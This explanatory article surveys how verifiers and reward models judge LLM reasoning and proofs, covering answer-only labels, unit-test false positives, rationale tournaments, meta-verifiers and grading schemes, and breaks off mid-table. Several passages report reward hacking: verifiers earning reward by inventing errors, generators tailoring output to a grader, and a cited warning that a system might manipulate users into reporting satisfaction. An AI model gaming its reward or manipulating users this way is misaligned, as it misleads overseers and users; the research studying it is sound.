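Average measures of a verifier's quality are a poor guide to how reliable its highest scores are. *UniScale* (2026) analysed 105,840 samples and found that a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time, and that the scores of wrong answers were spread out instead of bunched near the top. These findings are reassuring for small n, but rare high-scoring mistakes would barely change either of them.

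Results on selecting answers are mixed. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave a right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges simply accepted or rejected. On GPQA, the same score gave a right answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

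### How much a flaw should lower the score

Whether a verifier trained on answers will mark down bad reasoning depends partly on how informative bad reasoning is about the answer. Suppose a verifier can spot every flaw but is unsure of the answer. From the problem and the stated answer alone, it puts the odds that the answer is right at $O$. Let $u$ be the share of right answers with unsound reasoning. Practically all wrong answers have unsound reasoning, so Bayes' rule gives the odds after the verifier finds a flaw as

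$$O' = O \times \frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{wrong})} = O \times \frac{u}{1} = O\,u$$

Training pushes the score toward the matching probability. The table shows the result for a verifier that gave the answer an 80% chance of being correct (odds of 4 to 1) before it found a flaw.

| Problems and generator | Unsound share of right answers, $u$ | Ceiling if every right answer is accepted | Score after a flaw |
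|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, Llama-2 7B | 81% | 19% | 76% |
| Contest and olympiad problems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| GSM8K, a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model | 11% | 89% | 31% |

The middle row uses the counts from Guo and colleagues' expert annotations. The last row uses solutions that Uesato and colleagues selected by majority voting, so it describes voted answers rather than single samples.

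When many correct answers come from flawed reasoning, answer-only labels severely limit how well a verifier can judge reasoning, and they do little to teach it to penalise flaws. On GSM8K, a flaw is strong evidence that the answer is wrong, so a verifier trained only on answer labels should learn to look for flaws. On StrategyQA, a flaw hardly changes the probability that the answer is wrong.

The verifier's prior confidence in the answer also matters. If it gives a GSM8K answer a 99% probability of being correct, it should still give that answer 92% after finding a flaw in the reasoning. In this idealised model a sound solution always scores 100%, so it would still rank above the flawed one. But real scores are noisy, and features such as length or tone could easily outweigh an eight-point difference. A verifier that can solve the problem alone therefore gains little from reading the rationale.

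### Evidence that outcome reward models check steps

Uesato and colleagues provide the main evidence against the premise that verifiers learn to overlook unsound reasoning. They trained an ORM from a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using 96 sampled solutions per problem, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. They also had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training a PRM. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

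They then compared the ORM's predictions with both kinds of label on a separate set of 162 solutions, containing 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-only labels 77% of the time, even though the ORM had been trained only on the latter.

Part of that difference arises because the verifier scores each step without seeing later ones. If a solution first goes wrong at step five and reaches a wrong answer, the human labels mark steps one to four as correct, while the answer-only label marks every step as incorrect. At step two, the verifier has no access to the later error, so its score will tend to match the human label even if it has learned nothing about flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer.

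A second comparison, in the paper's appendix, avoids this problem by using only the last step of each solution. There the two labels differ only when the answer is right but the reasoning contains a mistake. The ORM still agreed more often with the human labels, so it must have predicted "incorrect" for more than half of the right answers with flawed reasoning. This result directly contradicts the premise for this model and dataset, but it rests on few cases. If about 11% of right answers had flawed reasoning, as in the solutions selected by voting, the set of 162 would contain fewer than 20 such cases.

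The selection experiment is larger. For each system, two raters checked each of 200 solutions to test problems, all with correct final answers. The ORM and the PRM selected solutions by weighted voting.

| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake (average of raters) | Both raters found a mistake | At least one rater did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
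| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

A verifier that ignored reasoning would in effect pick at random among the solutions with the winning answer, as majority voting does. The share of right answers with mistakes in their reasoning would then stay near 11.4%, but the ORM more than halved it.

The ranges of 4.8% to 18.0% for voting and 0.6% to 8.3% for the ORM are wide and overlap. They reflect disagreement between raters, whose kappa was only 0.34 when they judged whether a whole solution was free of mistakes. But the ORM did better than voting on both the lenient count, which requires both raters to find a mistake, and the strict count, so the evidence that it improved the reasoning is stronger than the overlap suggests.

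The evidence that the PRM improved it further is weak. Its 0.9-point advantage is about two solutions in 200. The PRM and ORM were also more likely to perform similarly because Uesato and colleagues had too few human labels to train the PRM from scratch, so they started it from the trained ORM.

The ORM helped less when the generator had been trained on its own right-answer solutions instead of human-written ones. With voting, 19.8% of that generator's right-answer solutions contained mistakes, and selection with an ORM reduced this to 12.4%. When the researchers trained the generator on the solutions an ORM scored highest, and also used an ORM for selection, the figure fell to 5.5%. Both training methods used only final-answer labels. Training on the ORM's scores led to sounder reasoning than checking answers directly, which is hard to explain unless the ORM had learned something about the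 steps.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the final answer internally. This is plausible for their model, which got 41% of the test problems wrong in a single attempt even after fine-tuning. They warn that the result may hold only in some domains, and may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without the written reasoning and how rarely incorrect steps lead to a correct answer. They also note that outside mathematics, bad behaviour can produce a good outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

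A correct answer on StrategyQA is weak evidence of sound reasoning. The questions have only two possible answers, so incorrect steps lead to the correct one about half the time, and a model may know the answer without any reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara found that verifiers trained on StrategyQA were better at picking sound solutions when their positive examples had sounder reasoning, so verifiers could learn more about soundness than they had learned from answer-only labels.

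The GSM8K result may not carry over to newer verifiers either. Current models solve nearly all grade-school word problems, so a verifier built on one could solve the problem itself and compare answers without checking any steps. The 2022 experiment is most relevant to verifiers working on problems too hard for them to solve alone.

### Resampling code against incomplete tests

The ceiling is easiest to observe in programming, where researchers can replace a weak check with a stronger one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Like answer-only labels, unit tests check only a program's results, not how it produces them. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers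 in a list. A model's program also rounded each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

One study used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier and measured correctness with much larger hidden test sets. For most models, it had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy, however many programs it writes. This was true of several weaker models compared with GPT-4o.

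Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when accepting a wrong program carries a penalty. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though generating programs carried no penalty, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

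Their theoretical model shows why later attempts are riskier. With figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the ceiling formula, an accepted program is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.87}{0.87+0.13\times0.25} = 96\% \text{ (easy)}, \qquad \frac{0.13}{0.13+0.87\times0.25} = 37\% \text{ (hard)}$$

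The model usually solves an easy task on the first attempt, so a rejection suggests that the task is hard. After one rejected program, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. Continuing on a hard task loses points on average if the penalty for a mistake is more than about 0.6 of the reward for a correct program. If there is no penalty, further attempts do not reduce accuracy in this model, but their benefit shrinks.

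The experiments cover only code, mostly with short tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, and people wrote the tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open the question of tests written by a language model, which might also reject correct programs.

Later work confirms the ceiling but narrows some of the conclusions. Iyengar reanalysed programs from 17 models on HumanEval and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication, though at first it seems to contradict the earlier finding because the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues mostly mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar means the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is $a$ in the formula above.

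Both results can be true because strong models write few wrong programs, but the ones they write are close to correct. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 87%. With Iyengar's acceptance rates, the ceilings are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.015} = 88\%, \qquad \frac{0.87}{0.87+0.13\times0.31} = 96\%$$

The strong model fools the tests twenty times as often with each wrong program and still has the higher ceiling.

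Reward models that give graded scores tend to accept more wrong answers from a stronger generator, but this effect mostly disappears when the acceptance threshold is set separately for each generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored all the stronger generator's answers higher, whether right or wrong. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking when all candidates come from one generator, so it should not affect ordinary best-of-n.

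The ceiling also matters less when n is small. Iyengar proves that false acceptances reduce success by at most n times the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong candidates. If tests accept one wrong program in 1,000, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point. For most competitive programming problems in CodeContests, the supplied example tests accepted no wrong programs, but for a few they accepted many. Resampling can therefore bring steady gains on most problems even if the ceiling is low on those few. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise attributes the shortfall to both the verifier's error rates and how well the generator covers the correct solutions, so the verifier's errors alone don't determine how well a sampling method works.

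### When answer-only labels are enough

Answer-only labels are enough when the user needs only the answer and the reference answers are reliable. Code rarely meets these conditions, because users will run a program on inputs the tests didn't cover.

When the reasoning matters too, answer-only labels can still be enough if correct answers with unsound reasoning are rare. A developer can estimate how rare they are by having people read a sample of the generator's correct-answer solutions. If 2% are unsound, even an accept-or-reject verifier that ignored the reasoning would select sound reasoning for about 98% of the correct answers it accepted. If the verifier gives graded scores and selects from thousands of samples, this estimate is no longer safe, and someone would have to check the selected solutions.

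If flawed reasoning often reaches right answers, what a verifier learns depends on whether it has to use the reasoning to predict whether the answer is right. It is more likely to do so when there are many possible answers, the problem is too hard for the verifier to solve alone, and mistakes usually lead to wrong answers. Grade-school arithmetic met these conditions for the models of 2022, but yes/no questions do not, and multiple-choice questions are little better. Olympiad problems have many possible answers, but half or more of the right answers may come from flawed arguments, so a flaw is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

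A direct test of whether a verifier judges reasoning is to give it pairs of solutions that reach the same right answer, one sound and one unsound, and count how often the sound one scores higher. A result near 50% means the verifier either doesn't use the reasoning or can't tell whether it is sound. Developers should repeat the test whenever they change or retrain the generator, because a generator trained on its own right-answer solutions can make more reasoning mistakes in such solutions than one trained on human-written solutions, as Uesato and colleagues found.

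## Labels for the soundness of a whole solution

The smallest change to the usual way of training a verifier is to keep one label per solution but label a solution as good only if its answer is right and its rationale is sound. The loss, the verifier's design and best-of-n selection can stay the same. The labels take more work to produce, because a person or a capable model has to read each rationale.

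### Training sets of differing soundness

Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether such labels change what a verifier selects. They split 2,290 StrategyQA questions into 1,603 for training and 687 for testing, and used Llama-2 7B as both the generator and the verifier. GPT-4 judged the rationales, with instructions to check that each claim agreed with the dataset's supporting facts and that each step followed, and to reject a rationale if in doubt. One rejected rationale reached the right answer, that Supreme Court justices serve longer than senators, through the false claims that justices serve nine-month terms and that nine months is longer than a senator's six years.

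GPT-4 may have mislabeled some rationales, since its agreement with the researchers was imperfect (a kappa of 0.62), but being too strict was probably not its main problem. The researchers read 100 of the StrategyQA rationales that GPT-4 had rejected and found only three without errors. Another 46 had only logical errors, 15 had only factual errors, and 31 had both. Adding back the wrongly rejected rationales would raise the share of right answers with sound rationales from 19% to perhaps 21–24%.

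They then built three training sets of equal size. All three used wrong-answer solutions as negative examples and differed only in the positive ones:

- **Low quality:** solutions with wrong answers, in which the researchers replaced the final answer with the right one and left the rationale alone.
- **Answer-only:** solutions with right answers, whatever their reasoning.
- **High quality:** solutions with right answers and rationales that GPT-4 accepted. It checked up to 20 solutions per question, and the researchers dropped the question if none passed.

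For each test question, the verifier chose among five candidates: one sound solution, two with correct answers but unsound reasoning, and two with wrong answers and unsound reasoning. Choosing at random would give a rationale accuracy of 20% and an answer accuracy of 60%. Using the same mix for every question separates the verifier's skill from the generator's, though it limits the test to questions that the generator can sometimes solve soundly.

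The verifier trained on the low-quality set had a rationale accuracy near chance, and the one trained on the high-quality set did significantly better than the answer-only verifier. The researchers also replaced the answer-only positives with sound ones, a tenth at a time. Rationale accuracy rose with the share of sound solutions, while answer accuracy hardly changed. The verifier must therefore have become better at choosing among solutions with the same answer, which answer-only labels do not directly reward.

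GPT-4 both selected the high-quality training examples and decided which test solutions were sound, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning GPT-4's preferences, such as a style of explanation, rather than soundness.

### Selecting rationales by tournament

Labelling with GPT-4 requires access to a stronger model. Kawabata and Sugawara's alternative, REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), uses the generator to judge its own rationales:

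1. The generator writes solutions to a training question, and the researchers keep eight with the right final answer.
2. They pair up the eight. For each pair, the same model reads the question, the right answer and both rationales, writes a justification, and names the rationale that is more factual and logical.
3. The model makes this comparison five times, and the majority decides the match. The order of the two rationales alternates, because language models often favour whichever comes first or second.
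4. The four winners go on to a second round and the last two to a final. The overall winner becomes the question's positive training example.

Each question takes seven matches of five comparisons, or 35 comparisons in total. Alternating the order of the two rationales reduces position bias but can't remove it, because one rationale comes first in three of the five comparisons. A model that always picked the first rationale would give that one the match 3–2.

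A REPS label means that a rationale won a tournament judged by the model itself, so the winner can still be unsound. Suppose one of the eight candidates is sound and the model prefers it 70% of the time in each match. It wins all three rounds with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The training set would contain more sound rationales than random selection would give, but most of its positives could still be unsound.

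Kawabata and Sugawara tested REPS on StrategyQA, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and DROP (questions that often require arithmetic on facts in a passage). They measured rationale accuracy on the fixed mix of five candidates, and answer accuracy on five fresh samples per question. They compared REPS with direct scoring, in which the same model rated each rationale separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and the rationale with the highest average rating became the positive example.

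| Dataset | Rationale accuracy, answer-only | Rationale accuracy, direct scoring | Rationale accuracy, REPS | Answer accuracy, answer-only | Answer accuracy, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90% | 44.99% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP | 36.02% | 40.66% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 30.39% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |

A verifier that always picked a right answer but ignored the reasoning would have a rationale accuracy of 33.3%, since one in three right-answer candidates is sound. The answer-only verifier exceeded this on ARC-Challenge, so it must have favoured sound reasoning or some feature correlated with it. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding that a verifier can learn something about steps from answer-only labels. On StrategyQA, the answer-only verifier's 30.1% is compatible with ignoring the reasoning. The REPS verifiers exceeded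 33.3% on all three datasets.

REPS improved the choice of reasoning much more than the choice of answer. On StrategyQA, answer accuracy rose by only one question out of 687. Rationale accuracy rose least on DROP. Kawabata and Sugawara think flawed reasoning rarely produces the right answer on that dataset, so answer-only labels are already a good guide to soundness.

The researchers also compared 100 pairs of rationales per dataset, without fixing the mix of candidates, and preferred the REPS verifier's choice 60% to 63% of the time. These preferences are relative, so a preferred rationale can still be unsound. In one of their examples, the REPS verifier chose a solution that listed a bee hummingbird at 0.4 grams and a pea at 0.2 grams, then concluded that the two would balance on a scale.

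Rationale accuracy fell and the winning rationales grew longer as Kawabata and Sugawara enlarged the tournament from 4 to 64 candidates and from 3 to 20 comparisons per match. They attribute this to the model's preference for long answers. Each extra round selects for length again, much as drawing more samples in best-of-n finds more solutions that the verifier overrates. More comparisons per match cancel random mistakes but don't remove a consistent preference. They suggest using a validation set to choose the tournament's size, but someone would first have to label that set for soundness.

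All these results come from one small model released in 2023, one random seed, and one to two thousand training questions per dataset. GPT-4 supplied the labels for measuring rationale accuracy. The experiments show that the positive examples matter, but they don't show how much a current model would gain from the same change.

### Proofs without a final answer

Many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final answer to compare with a reference, so the label has to come from a judgement of the argument. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained on such judgements, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally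 correct one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or severe gap. A proof that cited a published result also had to include a proof of that result.

The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis of any faults followed by a score. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward is

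$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earns half the reward.

Unlike the losses used for the GSM8K verifier, this reward does not train the score to be an estimate of a probability. Suppose the verifier assigns a 60% chance to a proof deserving 1 and a 40% chance to it deserving 0. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it answers 1, 0.5 if it answers 0.5 and 0.4 if it answers 0, so its best answer is 1, which does not show its uncertainty. In general, the best answer is the median of its probability distribution over scores. To rank proofs more finely, Shao and colleagues average the scores from many separate analyses of the same proof.

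### Checking the verifier's criticisms

A verifier can earn the full reward by reaching the correct score through unsound reasoning. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because of a mistake in its last case. A verifier that invents an error in the opening line and gives the proof 0 receives the same reward as one that finds the real mistake.

Shao and colleagues trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check the criticisms. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses to provide its training labels. An analysis scores 0 if none of the faults it reports are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it scores 1, unless it misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't match the faults. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating:

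$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example above, the verifier that invented an error now gets no reward. The meta-verifier doesn't check for faults that the verifier missed, so an analysis that reports no faults can pass even if the proof is plainly wrong. The score term covers that case, since a verifier that gives 1 to a proof whose correct score is 0 also gets no reward. The meta-verifier only has to check the reported faults, which Shao and colleagues consider easier than finding faults.

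With the extra reward term, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the quality, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

Newer models also sometimes reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, in which experts marked the first fatal error and any errors that a small correction would fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on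 a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. The average drop across eleven models was 12.3 percentage points.

Kong and colleagues also compared two rewards for training a 35-billion-parameter verifier, one based only on the verdict and one based also on the quality of the analysis. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained with the second reward rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Shao and colleagues had found no such improvement in verdicts, but the 4.8-point difference here amounts to fewer than five proofs.

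Other systems restrict what a critic may report. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) require a critic to quote the faulty passage, explain why it fails, and show how the failure undermines something the proof needs. The critic must not report a gap that a competent grader could fill without a new idea. An omission therefore counts as an error if repairing it would take a new lemma, a missing case or some other substantial mathematics.

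*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives the checker of criticisms much less freedom. The system rewrites a proof into components and examines each one, so it can report a gap that the rewriting introduced. The checker may dismiss a complaint only by quoting a passage from the original proof that correctly supplies the missing reasoning. Otherwise the complaint stands, even if the checker judges the critic's mathematics to be wrong. This rule makes it hard to dismiss a real flaw, but it also lets invented mathematical objections stand. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can reject such objections, at the risk of wrongly dismissing real ones.

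### Labelling more proofs with fewer experts

As a generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find and expert labels take longer to produce. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several judgements, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
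3. The researchers look at the analyses with the lowest score. If enough of them pass the check, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that passes, the label is 1. If the result is unclear, they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

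A label of 1 now means that repeated analyses found no confirmed flaw. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier cannot detect that kind of flaw, more analyses won't help. The flawed proof then enters the training set with a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it.

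The researchers also trained the generator to assess its own proofs, because it tended to rate them as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. A wrong proof could therefore earn up to 0.24 if the generator accurately described its flaws, but nothing if it rated the proof as correct.

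For their hardest tests, Shao and colleagues used the final model as both generator and verifier. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best using the criticisms. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six, with partial credit on another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

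The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on most of the other problems the generator identified the real gaps itself. On these 24 problems, the model's highest scores were therefore a good guide to expert judgement, even after heavy selection. But the contest results depend on the verifier, the generator, the revisions and the computing power, so they don't show how much of the success came from the soundness labels.

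*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among models to label proofs. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped the proofs by problem source, generator and prompt, had people check a sample from each group, and discarded any group where agreement with the human checkers was too low. They accepted 18 of the 30 groups they audited, with average agreement of 94.3%. The final training set had 20,904 examples, including human-written proofs. Checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling every proof by hand.

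Unanimity makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the proofs that are hardest to judge. The test set kept such proofs, and people labelled 141 as valid and 97 as invalid. After reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier also chose better proofs than its untrained version in a best-of-n test on 18 competition problems.

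After training, the smaller verifier reached 76.8% accuracy overall but still accepted about 43% of the invalid proofs. Its rejection rate for invalid proofs, averaged over the three types of error, rose from 44% to about 57%. To reach 76.8% overall, it must have accepted about 90% of the valid proofs, much as it did before training.

Training on the verdict alone also made the written analyses worse. A verifier that guesses is right about half the time, so rambling or repetitive analyses often earned a reward and could become more common until training collapsed. Yang and colleagues added another language model that withheld the reward from analyses with such faults. It flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of them in one sample. It also judged the writing without checking the mathematics, so a fluent analysis that reported a nonexistent error could still earn the full reward.

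Negative labels are easy to obtain if a researcher knows that a statement is false, since every claimed proof of it must be unsound. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test generators on claims that recent research has refuted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced no claimed proofs of the false statements from August 2026. The researchers have retired their older competition tests because models have improved so much, but they still call checking model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research mathematics. False statements provide no positive examples, so they cannot replace judgements of real proofs in training a verifier.

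### Accepting bad proofs and rejecting good ones

Graders both accept invalid proofs and reject valid ones. On Kong and colleagues' 888 proofs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted fewer of the invalid proofs (26.7%), but also fewer of the valid ones (78.9%). The researchers examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them, it had treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

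*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes the same strictness in a language model's grading of student work. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 86.7% of their ratings of solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.3%. The model often found a real mistake but gave it a harsher rating than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

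Selection again depends on the acceptance rate for bad candidates divided by the rate for good ones. The table applies this ratio to the 94 held-out proofs on which Kong and colleagues tested their verifier. Each row includes the training changes from the rows above it, and the last column assumes that half of the candidates are valid.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Ratio | Sound share of accepted proofs |
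|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 48.4% | 0.64 | 61% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 32.7% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Reward for the analysis as well | 66.1% | 27.9% | 0.42 | 70% |
| More expert labels | 56.8% | 20.2% | 0.36 | 74% |
| Repaired proofs added as positives | 81.4% | 23.0% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Eight verdicts, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 15.0% | 0.19 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, for comparison | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.32 | 76% |

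The extra expert labels came mostly from invalid proofs and made the verifier reject many more valid ones. Kong and colleagues' main measure, which balances accepting invalid proofs against rejecting valid ones, fell from 69.0 to 66.4. A system that could sample many proofs would still have benefited, because a larger share of those it accepted would have been sound. To correct the imbalance, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, checked the repaired proofs with stronger models, and added about 1,200 of them as positive examples.

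Requiring all eight verdicts to accept a proof lowered the acceptance rate for valid proofs only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the verdicts were independent, the rate would have fallen to 19%, so the verdicts on a given proof must be very similar. This similarity keeps the rule from rejecting most valid proofs, but it also explains why 15% of the invalid proofs passed all eight checks, when independent errors would have let almost none through.

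### Marking schemes and partial credit

Examiners often judge a proof against a marking scheme, or rubric, that awards points for particular results. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a seven-point scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. One scheme gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and errors that cap the total.

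A partial-credit score measures progress toward a proof. A solution that earns five points out of seven may contain useful mathematics but still fail to prove the result. Partial credit helps train a generator, because pass-or-fail labels give it nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. It can also help a verifier choose the most promising incomplete proof. But someone who needs a sound solution still has to separate complete proofs from nearly complete ones.

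A marking scheme also makes the grader's task easier. In preliminary tests, Qu and colleagues found that a 20-billion-parameter grader with the schemes did nearly as well as a 120-billion-parameter one, so they used the smaller model to supply rewards. The resulting four-billion-parameter generator scored 40% on a set of olympiad-style proof problems, or 57% with a procedure that let it reason for much longer. The schemes explain only part of this performance, because the generator had first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2.

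A marking scheme based on one reference solution can penalise a valid proof that uses a different method. The 48 experts who graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) were told to give full credit to any complete argument, whatever its method. They scored proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the presentation. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly tells the model to treat the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

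There is some direct evidence that schemes improve grading. In *RefGrader* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial-credit scores were closer to human scores when it first derived a scheme from reference solutions than when it graded in a single pass. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the best grader combined a strong model, problem-specific schemes and several gradings of each proof. When it selected among n proofs, it did almost as well as a perfect selector. The experiments covered only olympiad-style problems, for which good reference solutions usually exist.

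Marking schemes can also help on problems whose answers a program can check. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a scheme for each problem and to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. It detected solutions that reached correct answers through unsound reasoning with an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of such solutions it found with the share of its detections that were right. An existing process reward model scored 0.38, and a similar-sized model given only a list of common faults scored 0.55. Of the solutions that earned 10, 17.6% were still unsound, compared with 98.2% of those that earned 0.

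The same researchers trained two generators that differed only in that one was rewarded for right answers and the other for rubric scores. With the rubric reward, the share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one right answer, sound or not, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Rewarding the reasoning improved both this generator's reasoning and its answers, whereas REPS had mainly improved the choice of reasoning.

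In the solutions the researchers analysed, sudden jumps to a correct result fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the increase to longer derivations, which have more places where a small error can occur.

Gemini wrote the schemes, scored the training solutions and judged the final ones, so the generator may have learned to write solutions that suit Gemini's grading in particular. Human checks of Gemini's judgements gave an F1 score of 0.90 and no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained generator. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the schemes from that of a strong teacher. Doing so would require a comparison in which Gemini scored solutions without the schemes. The scorer also stayed fixed while the generator changed, so it could score new but valid arguments too low. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond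 Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that learned scores become easier to exploit and more prone to shared errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

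## Step labels written by human annotators

A whole-solution label can record that the reasoning is unsound, while step labels also show where it goes wrong. The annotator reads the problem and the solution so far, then labels the latest step, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

### Steps that are hard to label

This definition is clear when every earlier step is correct and useful. Annotators have more trouble with valid steps that make no progress, steps that follow from an earlier error, and steps that correct one.

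Researchers have used different rules for labeling the steps after an error. Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels, and had annotators stop at the first bad step. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had a language model label whole solutions and allowed steps after an error to be correct again. The table applies the three rules to a solution of this problem: A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. How many are left?

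| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rolls make a dozen. | Correct | Neutral | Correct |
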